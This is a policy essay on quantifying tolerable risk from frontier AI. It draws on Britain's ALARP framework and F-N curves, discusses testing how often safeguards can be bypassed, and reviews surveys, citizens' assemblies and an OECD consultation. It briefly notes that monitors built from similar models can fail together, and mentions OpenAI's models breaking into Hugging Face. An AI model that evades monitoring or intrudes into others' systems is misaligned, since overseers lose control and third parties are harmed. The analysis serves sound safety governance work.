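British regulators divide risks into three zones, and a risk below the upper limit may still have to be reduced. In the unacceptable zone, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow the activity. In the tolerable zone, people put up with a risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the broadly acceptable zone, people regard the risk as trivial and the regulator usually asks for nothing more. For members of the public, the tolerable zone lies between the table's figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

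ALARP means that a company must keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. HSE mentions a suggested upper factor of ten, so near the top of the tolerable zone a company might have to spend up to £10 to gain £1 of safety. Its inspectors' guide reduces the duty to two questions, which are what more the company could do and why it hasn't done it.

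Those questions would work fairly well for an AI company. It would have to list the safeguards it could add and justify each one it leaves out, and no precise risk estimate is needed to see that it lacks a safeguard its rivals already use. HSE also expects recognised good practice as a minimum, regardless of the estimated risk. But good practice for AI is very new, and the companies themselves are writing most of it.

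ALARP's cost test is less reassuring, because a company that can claim a low enough probability of an accident escapes most of the duty to improve. Suppose a company claims that its model has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. That is 0.01 expected deaths a year, worth £16,500 at the 2008 value. Even with the factor of ten, the company would not have to pay more than £165,000 a year to remove the risk entirely, which is less than many AI engineers earn. If the claimed chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be £16.5 million. HSE can use higher values for deaths that people especially dread, which would help, but not enough to make up for a hundredfold difference in the claimed probability.

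HSE also lets public concern outweigh a low calculated risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk was low. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the level often regarded as broadly acceptable, yet HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks. HSE calls its figures guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Industry has not always done so, and *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this misuse.

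The framework is old but still in force. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on one person's risk doesn't distinguish between people dying one at a time and many dying at once, so regulators draw a frequency-number (F-N) curve. It plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. The limit is a downward-sloping line on this graph, because people want bigger disasters to be rarer.

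HSE has published one point for such a line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the case of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. The criterion applies only to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls on a site, and HSE warns that it may not hold even for burst dams or crowd crushes. Applying it to AI therefore only illustrates the method and has no official standing.

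To extend the point into a line, one has to choose a slope. HSE's chemical-site guide assumes a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. In symbols,

F = 0.01/N

At N = 50 this gives 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. At N = 1,000 it gives 1 in 100,000 a year.

Suppose society applies that limit, a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, to frontier AI as a whole, and 20 models are in use. Dividing it equally would allow each model a 1 in 2,000,000 chance a year. If every model were allowed the full 1 in 100,000, the total would be 20 times the limit, or about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is the frequency HSE tolerates for an accident that kills 50.

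All 20 AI models put the same people at risk, and those people care about the total, so no one company should have the whole of HSE's 1 in 100,000 criterion to itself. HSE does not divide the criterion among chemical plants, but each plant has its own neighbours. How to split the risk among AI models is a harder question. Equal shares are simple, but they give a model that diagnoses cancer the same allowance as one that makes cartoons, and they shrink whenever somebody launches another model. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly judge risks one by one and rarely include a method for adding them up, even for a single model.

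The slope matters more still. Someone with a stronger aversion to large accidents might want the frequency to fall with the square of the deaths. If the line still passes through HSE's point, it becomes

F = 0.5/N<sup>2</sup>

| Deaths in one accident (N or more) | Yearly limit, F = 0.01/N | Share for each of 20 models | Yearly limit, F = 0.5/N<sup>2</sup> | Share for each of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
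| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 40 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 40 trillion |

The steeper line is 20 times stricter for an accident that kills 1,000 people and 20,000 times stricter for one that kills a million. We can't tell from the accident data which line is right.

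The case against the steeper line is that a death is no worse for the victim when 999 other people die too, and that money spent on preventing one huge accident might have saved more lives if spent on preventing small ones. HSE's guide noted that research had questioned such formulas, and told inspectors to look at expected deaths instead. The case for the steeper line is that a very large disaster also destroys what people need to recover, such as hospitals, food supplies and a working government. That hardly matters in a disaster that kills a few hundred people but does in one that kills several million, so giving extra weight to large disasters seems more reasonable for AI catastrophes than for chemical plant accidents.

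### Where AI breaks the method

A limit on a model's accident rate is easy to calculate, but it is very hard to check that a model meets it. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 2 million a year would take about 6 million years of operation without an accident. Twenty models running for five years provide only 100 years of operation, which, even without an accident, would rule out only rates above roughly 3% a year.

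Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty and got around it by analyzing the reactor part by part. For the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they built a risk model of a meltdown, much like the cyberattack model described earlier. This method depends on engineers being able to list the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose AI does not meet this condition, because it operates in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque and it can fail in ways that hide its errors.

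That leaves expert judgement, and experts can differ widely. Suppose three teams estimate the yearly chance of a 1,000-death AI accident at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 1 in 3,000, more than 30 times the limit of 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 100,000 and would just pass. The choice of how to combine guesses could therefore decide whether the industry may continue. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can give a false sense of precision. They add that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate at all, so a curve based on deaths would miss them.

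Correlated failures can put the industry over the limit even when every company keeps to its share. Suppose one shared flaw makes all 20 models fail together and kills 20,000 people instead of 1,000. On the milder line, each model's share is 1 in 2 million, which is also the limit for an accident that kills 20,000. On the steeper line, each share is 1 in 40 million, but the limit for 20,000 deaths is 1 in 800 million, so the industry would be 20 times over the limit.

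Three safeguards at a single company that each fail once in 100 attempts will all fail together once in a million attempts, provided that the failures are independent. If one trick defeats all three, they will fail together once in 100 attempts. Developers often build monitors from models much like the ones they monitor, so it is risky to assume that the failures are independent.

Irreversible harm undermines ALARP in particular, because the framework relies on regular reviews to correct mistakes. A chemical company can shut a plant after a bad review, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. When dangers are irreversible and uncertain, HSE generally demands stricter measures and sometimes gives more weight to the consequences than to the likelihood. It also considers a ban where the benefits cannot justify the risk.

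But caution can also lead to deaths. HSE gives the example of electricity, which exposes people to a risk of death of around one in a million a year but saves many more lives than it takes. A strict limit on electricity in 1890, based on the evidence available then, might have left hospitals without it. Those who favour waiting can reply that a delayed benefit still arrives, while extinction is permanent. That is true for humanity as a whole, but a patient who dies during the delay never receives the benefit. The argument therefore supports short delays to put a specific safeguard in place much better than it supports open-ended ones.

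### Using the numbers to set safeguards

These problems rule out using the number to certify that a model is safe. Koessler and colleagues describe a more modest use, citing American nuclear regulators, who use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

The method runs the earlier arithmetic in reverse. Suppose analysts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that criminals would use a model without safeguards in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The model's allowed share of the risk is 1 in 2 million, which is 2,000 times smaller, so its safeguards must stop at least 99.95% of attempts, letting through no more than 1 in 2,000. Testers can roughly check this. If they make 6,000 varied attempts to get past the safeguards and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. They can do this in a few weeks, whereas checking the 1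 in 2 million limit directly would take 6 million years without an attack.

Real criminals may try things that the testers did not think of, and the starting estimate of 1 in 1,000 may be badly wrong. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the safeguards have to stop 99.995%. A safety margin helps, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one to allow for weak tests and for abilities that emerge later. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave it out.

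Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' frameworks against this pairing of danger levels with safeguards. Campos and colleagues, who designed it, add that developers have few safeguards to choose from for the gravest dangers. If the best available safeguards stop 99% of attempts and the calculation requires 99.95%, the developer has to hold back the capability. The calculation is useful here even if the required figure is not exact.

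They also accept that full quantification is some way off, and suggest that until then a probability be attached to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only illustrative, and damage to infrastructure need not kill anyone, but 10% a year is 500 times the frequency at which HSE considers a 50-death accident intolerable. A company that published such a figure would at least have to explain the difference.

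Numbers used this way can still become a formality. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already taken. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. By that standard, a developer should do the calculation before training, when it can still change the design, and repeat it as evidence comes in.

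None of this supplies the tolerated level of risk, on which the rest depends. Britain got a number from the Canvey Island case because ministers had to decide, in front of Parliament, about a specific site with people living nearby. No comparable decision has been made about AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that public deliberation would have to create a consensus, because AI has no accident record and no existing consensus to write down. It also argues that, as of April, no major jurisdiction had taken the regulatory action this requires.

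## Asking the public

A regulator that wants to know how much AI risk people would accept can ask them in three ways. A survey shows what a whole population thinks before anyone has explained the subject. In a deliberative process, a selected group of citizens learns about a question, discusses it and gives a considered judgement. An open consultation lets anybody comment on a draft. The three methods work best in that order, because the organisers of a deliberation can use a survey to find out what people disagree about, and a consultation is of little use until there is something specific to object to.

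### Surveys and choice experiments

For a representative survey, pollsters question 1,000 or 2,000 people who resemble the population in age, sex, region and income. They tell respondents almost nothing beyond the question itself. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone could move the resulting percentage by about three points in either direction, which is precise enough for most purposes. Surveys about AI risk mislead more often because somebody treats the answer to one question as the answer to another than because of sampling error.

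Counting how many people worry about AI doesn't show where to set a limit on risk, because worry depends both on how likely people think a disaster is and on how much risk they will accept. A woman who fears AI may still accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster in exchange for better medicine. Her neighbour may be unworried because he assumes the chance is one in a billion, and he would be appalled by 1 in 10,000. Counting the people who want governments to make AI safety a priority doesn't show where to set the limit either.

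A choice experiment gets closer, because it makes people give something up. Suppose respondents compare two ways of releasing a medical AI model (all the numbers are invented). In one, patients get it now, with a yearly chance of 10 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people. In the other, patients wait three months and the chance falls to 2 in 100,000. Each respondent answers a dozen such questions with different figures, and analysts look for the weights that best explain the choices. Say they find

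dissatisfaction = 0.06 × risk + 0.12 × delay

with the risk in chances per 100,000 a year and the delay in months. One month of waiting then counts as much as two chances in 100,000, so people would wait up to four months for the cut from 10 to 2.

The regulator can now work out a limit without asking anyone to name one. If a first set of safeguards takes two months and lowers the risk from 10 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, that reduction is worth up to three months of waiting, so the developer should add them. If a second set takes another three months and lowers the risk from 4 to 2, that reduction is worth only one month, so the developer can leave them out. The implied limit is 4 in 100,000.

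This limit is meaningless if respondents react to the word "accident" and ignore the figures. Analysts can check by giving half the sample risks ten times smaller. If that half makes the same choices, people were not weighing the probabilities. The weights are also averages, so they hide anyone who would refuse the risk whatever the benefit. Nor do they show whether the patients who wait are the people the accident would kill.

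### What people have told pollsters

Recent surveys on AI have mostly asked simpler questions. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants to mobilise the public over AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned than average about its harms. But respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. This low ranking does not show that they would tolerate a high risk from AI, since people expect planes not to crash even though few would list plane crashes among the world's biggest problems.

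Polls have found that about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. But when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people to find ones that would move people to act, existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. Someone can be unmoved by a warning about extinction and still want a very strict limit on the chance of it.

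The most recent of these polls on safety requirements and slower development comes from another campaigner, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to restrain advanced AI. It surveyed 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 and showed them pairs of opposing statements. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI systems, rejected "fast-and-loose development" and wanted companies to answer for the harm they cause. A majority that large would probably remain if the statements were reworded somewhat. But hardly anyone favours development described as "fast-and-loose", so the result reveals little about how long voters would wait for a safer model or how much they would pay for one.

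In an official 2023 survey, 28% of the British public thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 9% of the 4,260 AI researchers it surveyed around the world in the summer of 2024 agreed. The response rate was 7.6%, so the researchers who answered may not be typical. The two groups differed much less over what might go wrong. Both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list of possible harms. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service. Thresholds set only for mass-casualty events would cover very little of that list, so regulators have reason to ask people which harms to count before asking how much of each they would accept.

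O'Donovan and colleagues cite one survey question that did use the word "acceptable". Of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Most respondents agreed that there should be a limit, but the question didn't specify one.

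Pollsters have also asked different groups about a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports responses from three groups. About 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and 93% of 89 people agreed in March 2026 while waiting for a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The figures don't form a trend, because both the year and the audience changed, but they do show how much agreement depends on who is asked. The statement also doesn't include a probability of extinction or any sacrifice needed to reduce the risk, so people can agree with it without committing to give anything up.

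### From a lottery to a recommendation

The best-known deliberative process is the citizens' assembly. Organisers choose members by lottery, brief them, give them time to argue, and collect their recommendations. An assembly can produce reasons and conditions that a poll would miss, such as "only if an outside body has tested it". It is much too small to measure opinion. If 40 members split 24 to 16, support in the population could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. A pure lottery for 40 places would also leave out a group that makes up 5% of the population about one time in eight, so organisers usually adjust the draw to get a mix closer to the population's.

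In November 2025, an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland deliberated on how society should govern AI. The members were randomly selected to reflect the diversity of the population. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and the association Demoscan, drawing on an earlier survey of 734 residents of the region. The AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes heavy use of AI despite serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

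They turned their concerns into issues, objectives and finally 20 proposals, which appeared in February 2026 in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The proposals centre on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The organisers offer them to policymakers and civil society as a "compass", which doesn't require any specific action. Privacy and control are principles rather than risk levels, so a regulator couldn't use them to decide whether to allow a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

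An assembly in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, got closer to people with power. It considered how digital progress and AI could support a self-determined life in old age. The members met from April to June 2026 and handed their recommendations to the president of the state parliament on 23 June, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026). They proposed, among other things, a chatbot as the central contact for questions about long-term care. This is a decision about where to use AI, which a state government can make alone. It has much less control over how dangerous a model built in California may be, which may be one reason citizens' panels tend to be asked where to use AI.

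Missions Publiques (2021) describes an earlier panel on AI and the European Union. The panel's members, also chosen by lot, met over three weekends. Like this panel, any panel on risk should have a committee to oversee the process and should record its members' attitudes before and after.

An event can be called an assembly without having any of this. On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute hosted the one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) describes it as focused on pushing for regulation, and *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists scheduled speakers including senators from both sides, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, union presidents and Steve Bannon, a former senior adviser to Donald Trump. None of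 these three reports mentions a lottery or a panel of ordinary citizens.

The event produced a set of political demands. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process, a complete ban on superintelligence, and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted the president to act without waiting for Congress. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause. That week, President Trump had called such warnings part of a "hoax". Getting Sanders and Bannon to agree was an achievement, and the event may well have put more pressure on politicians than the Swiss citizens did. But the host had campaigned for limits on AI for years, so the event can't show what a cross-section of Americans would conclude after hearing both sides.

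The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day stakeholder assembly of 99 people, held in spring 2026. The participants recommended that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The idea is reasonable, though it came from people with a stake in the subject rather than from randomly chosen members of the public.

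### Using AI to ask more people

Assemblies stay small because they need venues, facilitators and money to pay members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) report in *Position* that assemblies typically have 50 to 200 people, and that even well-funded deliberative polls, which need trained facilitators and careful sampling, reach only a few hundred. Organisers have reached more people by running several formats together. The European Commission's Conference on the Future of Europe, in 2021 and 2022, combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with national panels and a multilingual website that drew five million visitors. An article in Fortune (2023) used it as a model for a global assembly on AI, alongside local ones.

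Enríquez and colleagues argue that language models could let far more people deliberate properly. A model can summarise thousands of contributions, translate between participants as they talk, point out where they agree, and help people who struggle to put a view into words. They argue that it should not reach conclusions on anyone's behalf. They also warn that language models lean towards Western cultural values, tend to tell users what they want to hear, and often underrepresent minority views when summarising a debate. Underrepresenting minority views matters a great deal when setting a risk limit, because the minority might be the people most exposed to the harm.

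Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, receives an AI-written summary of a citizen's submission only if the citizen confirms that it is accurate, according to *Supercooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of a workshop on AI and democracy. This catches errors in individual summaries, but nobody can check in the same way that a summary of 10,000 submissions is fair. Workshop participants also noted that AI becomes less useful when people want opposing things, as they do when some want a medicine sooner and others want a safer model. The model summarising what citizens want may also belong to a company they want to restrain, which would be a conflict of interest.

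### The 2024 survey and consultation on thresholds

An open consultation costs very little. A regulator publishes a draft or a list of questions, anyone can reply, and the replies contain arguments and corrections that the regulator had not considered. It is a mistake to count the replies as votes, because respondents are self-selected. Enríquez and colleagues also point out that agencies can receive huge numbers of near-identical comments from people who never engage with one another.

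The OECD ran a consultation on AI thresholds from 26 July to 1 October 2024, alongside an expert survey. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report on both in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. For the survey, they invited 379 experts from inside and outside the OECD's network, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end.

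The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly opposed letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They also wanted international harmonisation (1.14).

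Their answers on acceptable risk were close to the three zones that British regulators use. They supported a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower limit below which no further action is needed (0.91), and the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle in between (0.90). But they were evenly balanced on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable.

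The experts were less enthusiastic about the public. Schuett and colleagues asked whose input should go into setting thresholds:

| Source of input | Average agreement, from −2 to +2 |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

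With about 125 answers to each statement, the small gap between companies and affected people could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the public's last place. Some participants reasoned that ordinary people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. Such knowledge matters for estimating a risk, but much less for deciding how much of it to accept. On how to justify a risk threshold, the experts gave mild support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral about using the risks people already take in daily life (−0.02). None of the statements was about asking people what they would accept.

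The consultation was meant to bring in views that the survey missed. Schuett and colleagues announced it through a blog post, emails and LinkedIn, and 45 people took part over nearly ten weeks. At least three of them had also answered the expert survey. The first of the six questions asked which publications participants had found useful, and they recommended 79 resources. The most popular, with 11 mentions, was the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. Schuett was also the lead author of the survey. The consultation was a decent way to collect references, but not to hear from the general public.

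Still, the comments had some value as arguments. Of the 45 participants, 25 called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 thought compute thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold. One participant objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

Neither exercise represented the public. Nearly two-thirds of the experts who gave their details were men, and two-thirds lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative. They also concede that they may have implied that thresholds were a good idea by asking so much about them without asking whether participants agreed.

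Neither the experts nor the consultation participants were asked what level of risk is acceptable. None of these surveys, assemblies and consultations has produced a numerical limit on AI risk. Nobody seems to have asked the public for one, so the lack of a limit doesn't necessarily mean the public couldn't supply one.

### Reasons to distrust the answers

A sceptic could say that asking the public would have been pointless because people don't understand small probabilities. This objection has some merit. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people underestimate exponential growth, even if they are highly educated and know about the bias, so a risk that doubles every few months may seem less dangerous than it is.

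But experts' estimates are not much steadier. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. O'Donovan and colleagues think asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake, because it hides how uncertain they are. A citizens' panel cannot wait for experts to agree, but it can be told the range of estimates and asked for a limit that would hold whichever expert turns out to be right. The choice experiment also avoids part of the problem, because people compare two risks instead of coming up with a figure themselves.

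Framing, the effect of wording on answers, is a bigger problem. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction or something close to it, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud. A campaigner could accurately quote whichever of the two figures suited. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since another 4% worried about alignment and control, which had its own category.

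The Harvard audience answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, which added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their median estimate before the talk was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Nobody can say how much of that gap came from the added words, because the people, the year and the answer format also differed. A regulator could measure the effect of wording by giving two versions of a question to random halves of one sample. A limit that 80% support under one wording and 45% under the other doesn't have a public mandate yet, but if support stays at about 70% under both, the choice of wording didn't produce it.

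A more serious objection is that organisers steer people to the answer they want, and what happened next at Harvard bears on it. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. Attendees answered the same questions before and after, and the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

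| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most, and their confidence in their answers also rose the most. There were too few "experts" to support a conclusion, and only two of them changed their minds. But a citizens' panel consists almost entirely of newcomers, so if an hour with one persuasive author can shift their views this much, whoever chooses the speakers has a great deal of influence. Kestin and Soares interpret the shift as people updating their beliefs in response to arguments. That may be right, and a briefing is meant to teach people something, but their design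 can't separate learning from persuasion because nobody heard a talk from the other side.

Sponsors can also influence opinion outside the room. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate a declaration of 34 principles on AI and was running an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. It published its poll the same month and held its Assembly in September. The Seismic Foundation, which ran the five-country survey, is among the organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). None of this makes their figures false, and AI companies have far more money to promote opposing views. But people tend to treat connected sources as if they were independent, which Enríquez and colleagues list as correlation neglect. A politician who sees a poll, a declaration,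 an advertisement and a packed hall may therefore treat them as four independent signs of public opinion, even though one organisation was involved in all of them.

The last objection is that opinion changes faster than rules. The Harvard talk changed people's opinions within about an hour, although the study didn't check whether the change lasted. Over a longer period, opinion looks steadier. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about loss of control stayed at around 60% through nearly three years of alarming headlines. But all of these polls came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a regulator relying on them now would be guessing how that summer affected opinion.

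Some of this movement is harmless. People should revise their estimate of how likely a disaster is when the evidence changes, but they have less reason to revise the likelihood they would accept, which is what a threshold should be based on. Answers to a question that states the risk and asks whether it is acceptable should therefore stay valid longer than answers to a question about worry. A permanent assembly, like the one the University of Edinburgh report recommends, could also review the limit on a fixed schedule, so that it doesn't shift after every scandal.

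### A design that could produce a number

The question should name one harm, one period and one trade-off. It could read: "AI models used in this country might contribute to an accident or attack that kills at least 1,000 people. What is the highest yearly chance of this that you would accept, if a lower chance meant waiting longer for new medicines?" The wording covers all models together, and a table would show how much delay each reduction in risk would cause. The answers could range from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10 million, and include "none, however long the delay". Each should appear in several forms, such as "about once in 10,000 years, if nothing changed", and next to an existing limit from another industry.

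The regulator could begin with a choice experiment on about 3,000 people, including the check with smaller risks. It could then recruit 200 citizens by lottery, pay them, and divide them into four panels of 50 that work separately over several weekends. Using four panels instead of one would let the regulator compare their results. If all four finish near the same level, the result probably doesn't depend on one forceful member or one charming expert. If their levels differ widely, the regulator has learned that the public has no settled view. People abroad who bear the risk would also need a way to take part, since a national lottery would not include them.

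The briefing could steer panel members more than any other part of the process. Two teams that disagree, perhaps one from the AI industry and one from its critics, should each write half of it, under an oversight committee that neither side controls. The briefing should give the full range of expert estimates and explain why they differ. Two panels could hear the industry's case first, and the other two could hear the critics' case first. The organisers should also question another few hundred people, who receive no briefing, before and after the deliberation, so that a change caused by the news isn't mistaken for a result of the deliberation. If an AI system summarises the discussions, members should approve the summary, and the system should not come from a company that the limit would bind.

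The output should show how members' answers are spread. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, favours looking for common ground among a large majority. For a number, that is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose the 200 members answer like this:

| Highest yearly chance a member would accept | Members | Members who could accept this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 40 (20%) |
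| 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 100 (50%) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 60 | 160 (80%) |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 40 | 200 (100%) |

If 80% must agree before the regulator permits a level of risk, the limit is 1 in 1,000,000. If 80% must agree before it forbids one, the same answers give a limit of 1 in 100,000, ten times higher, because only 1 in 10,000 is ruled out. Requiring a large majority to permit a risk suits harms that nobody can undo, while requiring one to forbid it suits harms that a later decision could repair. The regulator has to choose the rule before it sees the votes, or it will in effect be choosing the limit itself.

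The open consultation comes last. The regulator publishes the proposed limit with the panels' reasons and dissents and the estimated cost. It asks people to point out specific errors, such as a route to harm that the briefing left out or a safeguard that would take a year instead of three months. It answers each argument regardless of how many people sent it. The authority that will set the threshold should promise, before the lottery takes place, to adopt the resulting limit or explain in public why it has not. Otherwise 200 people will have given up their weekends to produce advice that the authority can ignore without explanation.

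## Turning public judgement into a binding rule

A promise to adopt the public's limit has little effect unless the authority making it can enforce the limit. If the panels settle on a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 but the authority that convened them can't stop a release, developers can carry on as before. A company, a standards body, a regulator or a legislature could make the final decision, but each lacks something the role requires.

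| Who decides | Expertise | Speed | Claim to decide for the public | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Knows its own models best | Days | Weak, because it profits from release | Over itself only |
| Standards body | Strong on test methods | Usually years | Weak on questions of value | None, unless a law relies on its standards |
| Regulator | Depends on its staff and access | Months | Borrowed from the legislature | Orders and fines |
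| Legislature | Relies on advice | Often years | Strongest, since voters can remove its members | Can create all of these powers |

A company can act fastest, but competition can lead it to reverse its decisions just as quickly. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She also reports that OpenAI released Astra after the researchers who tested it told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. They want government, academia and civil society to help set AI thresholds.

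A law is harder to abandon, but parts of it can quickly become outdated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in June 2026 that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act. The AI Act's compute threshold already has this problem. It applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice warned in July 2025 that it could soon apply to hundreds. (Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of part of the code.) A regulator could keep updating such thresholds, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect that to be difficult. They would rather regulate large AI developers as companies, as American law often does in finance and insurance.

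In these examples, the proxy goes out of date. The risk that people will tolerate probably changes more slowly, so different bodies can be responsible for each. Suppose a legislature decides that all AI models together may pose at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of an accident or attack that kills 1,000 people. The regulator divides this limit among the models in use and works out which capabilities and safeguards are compatible with each share. A standards body specifies how testers should attack the safeguards, and the company supplies the evidence. The regulator can then revise its capability tests every few months, but only the legislature can loosen the limit. The EU has built several parts of such a system, but not the limit itself.

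### How the EU wrote its code

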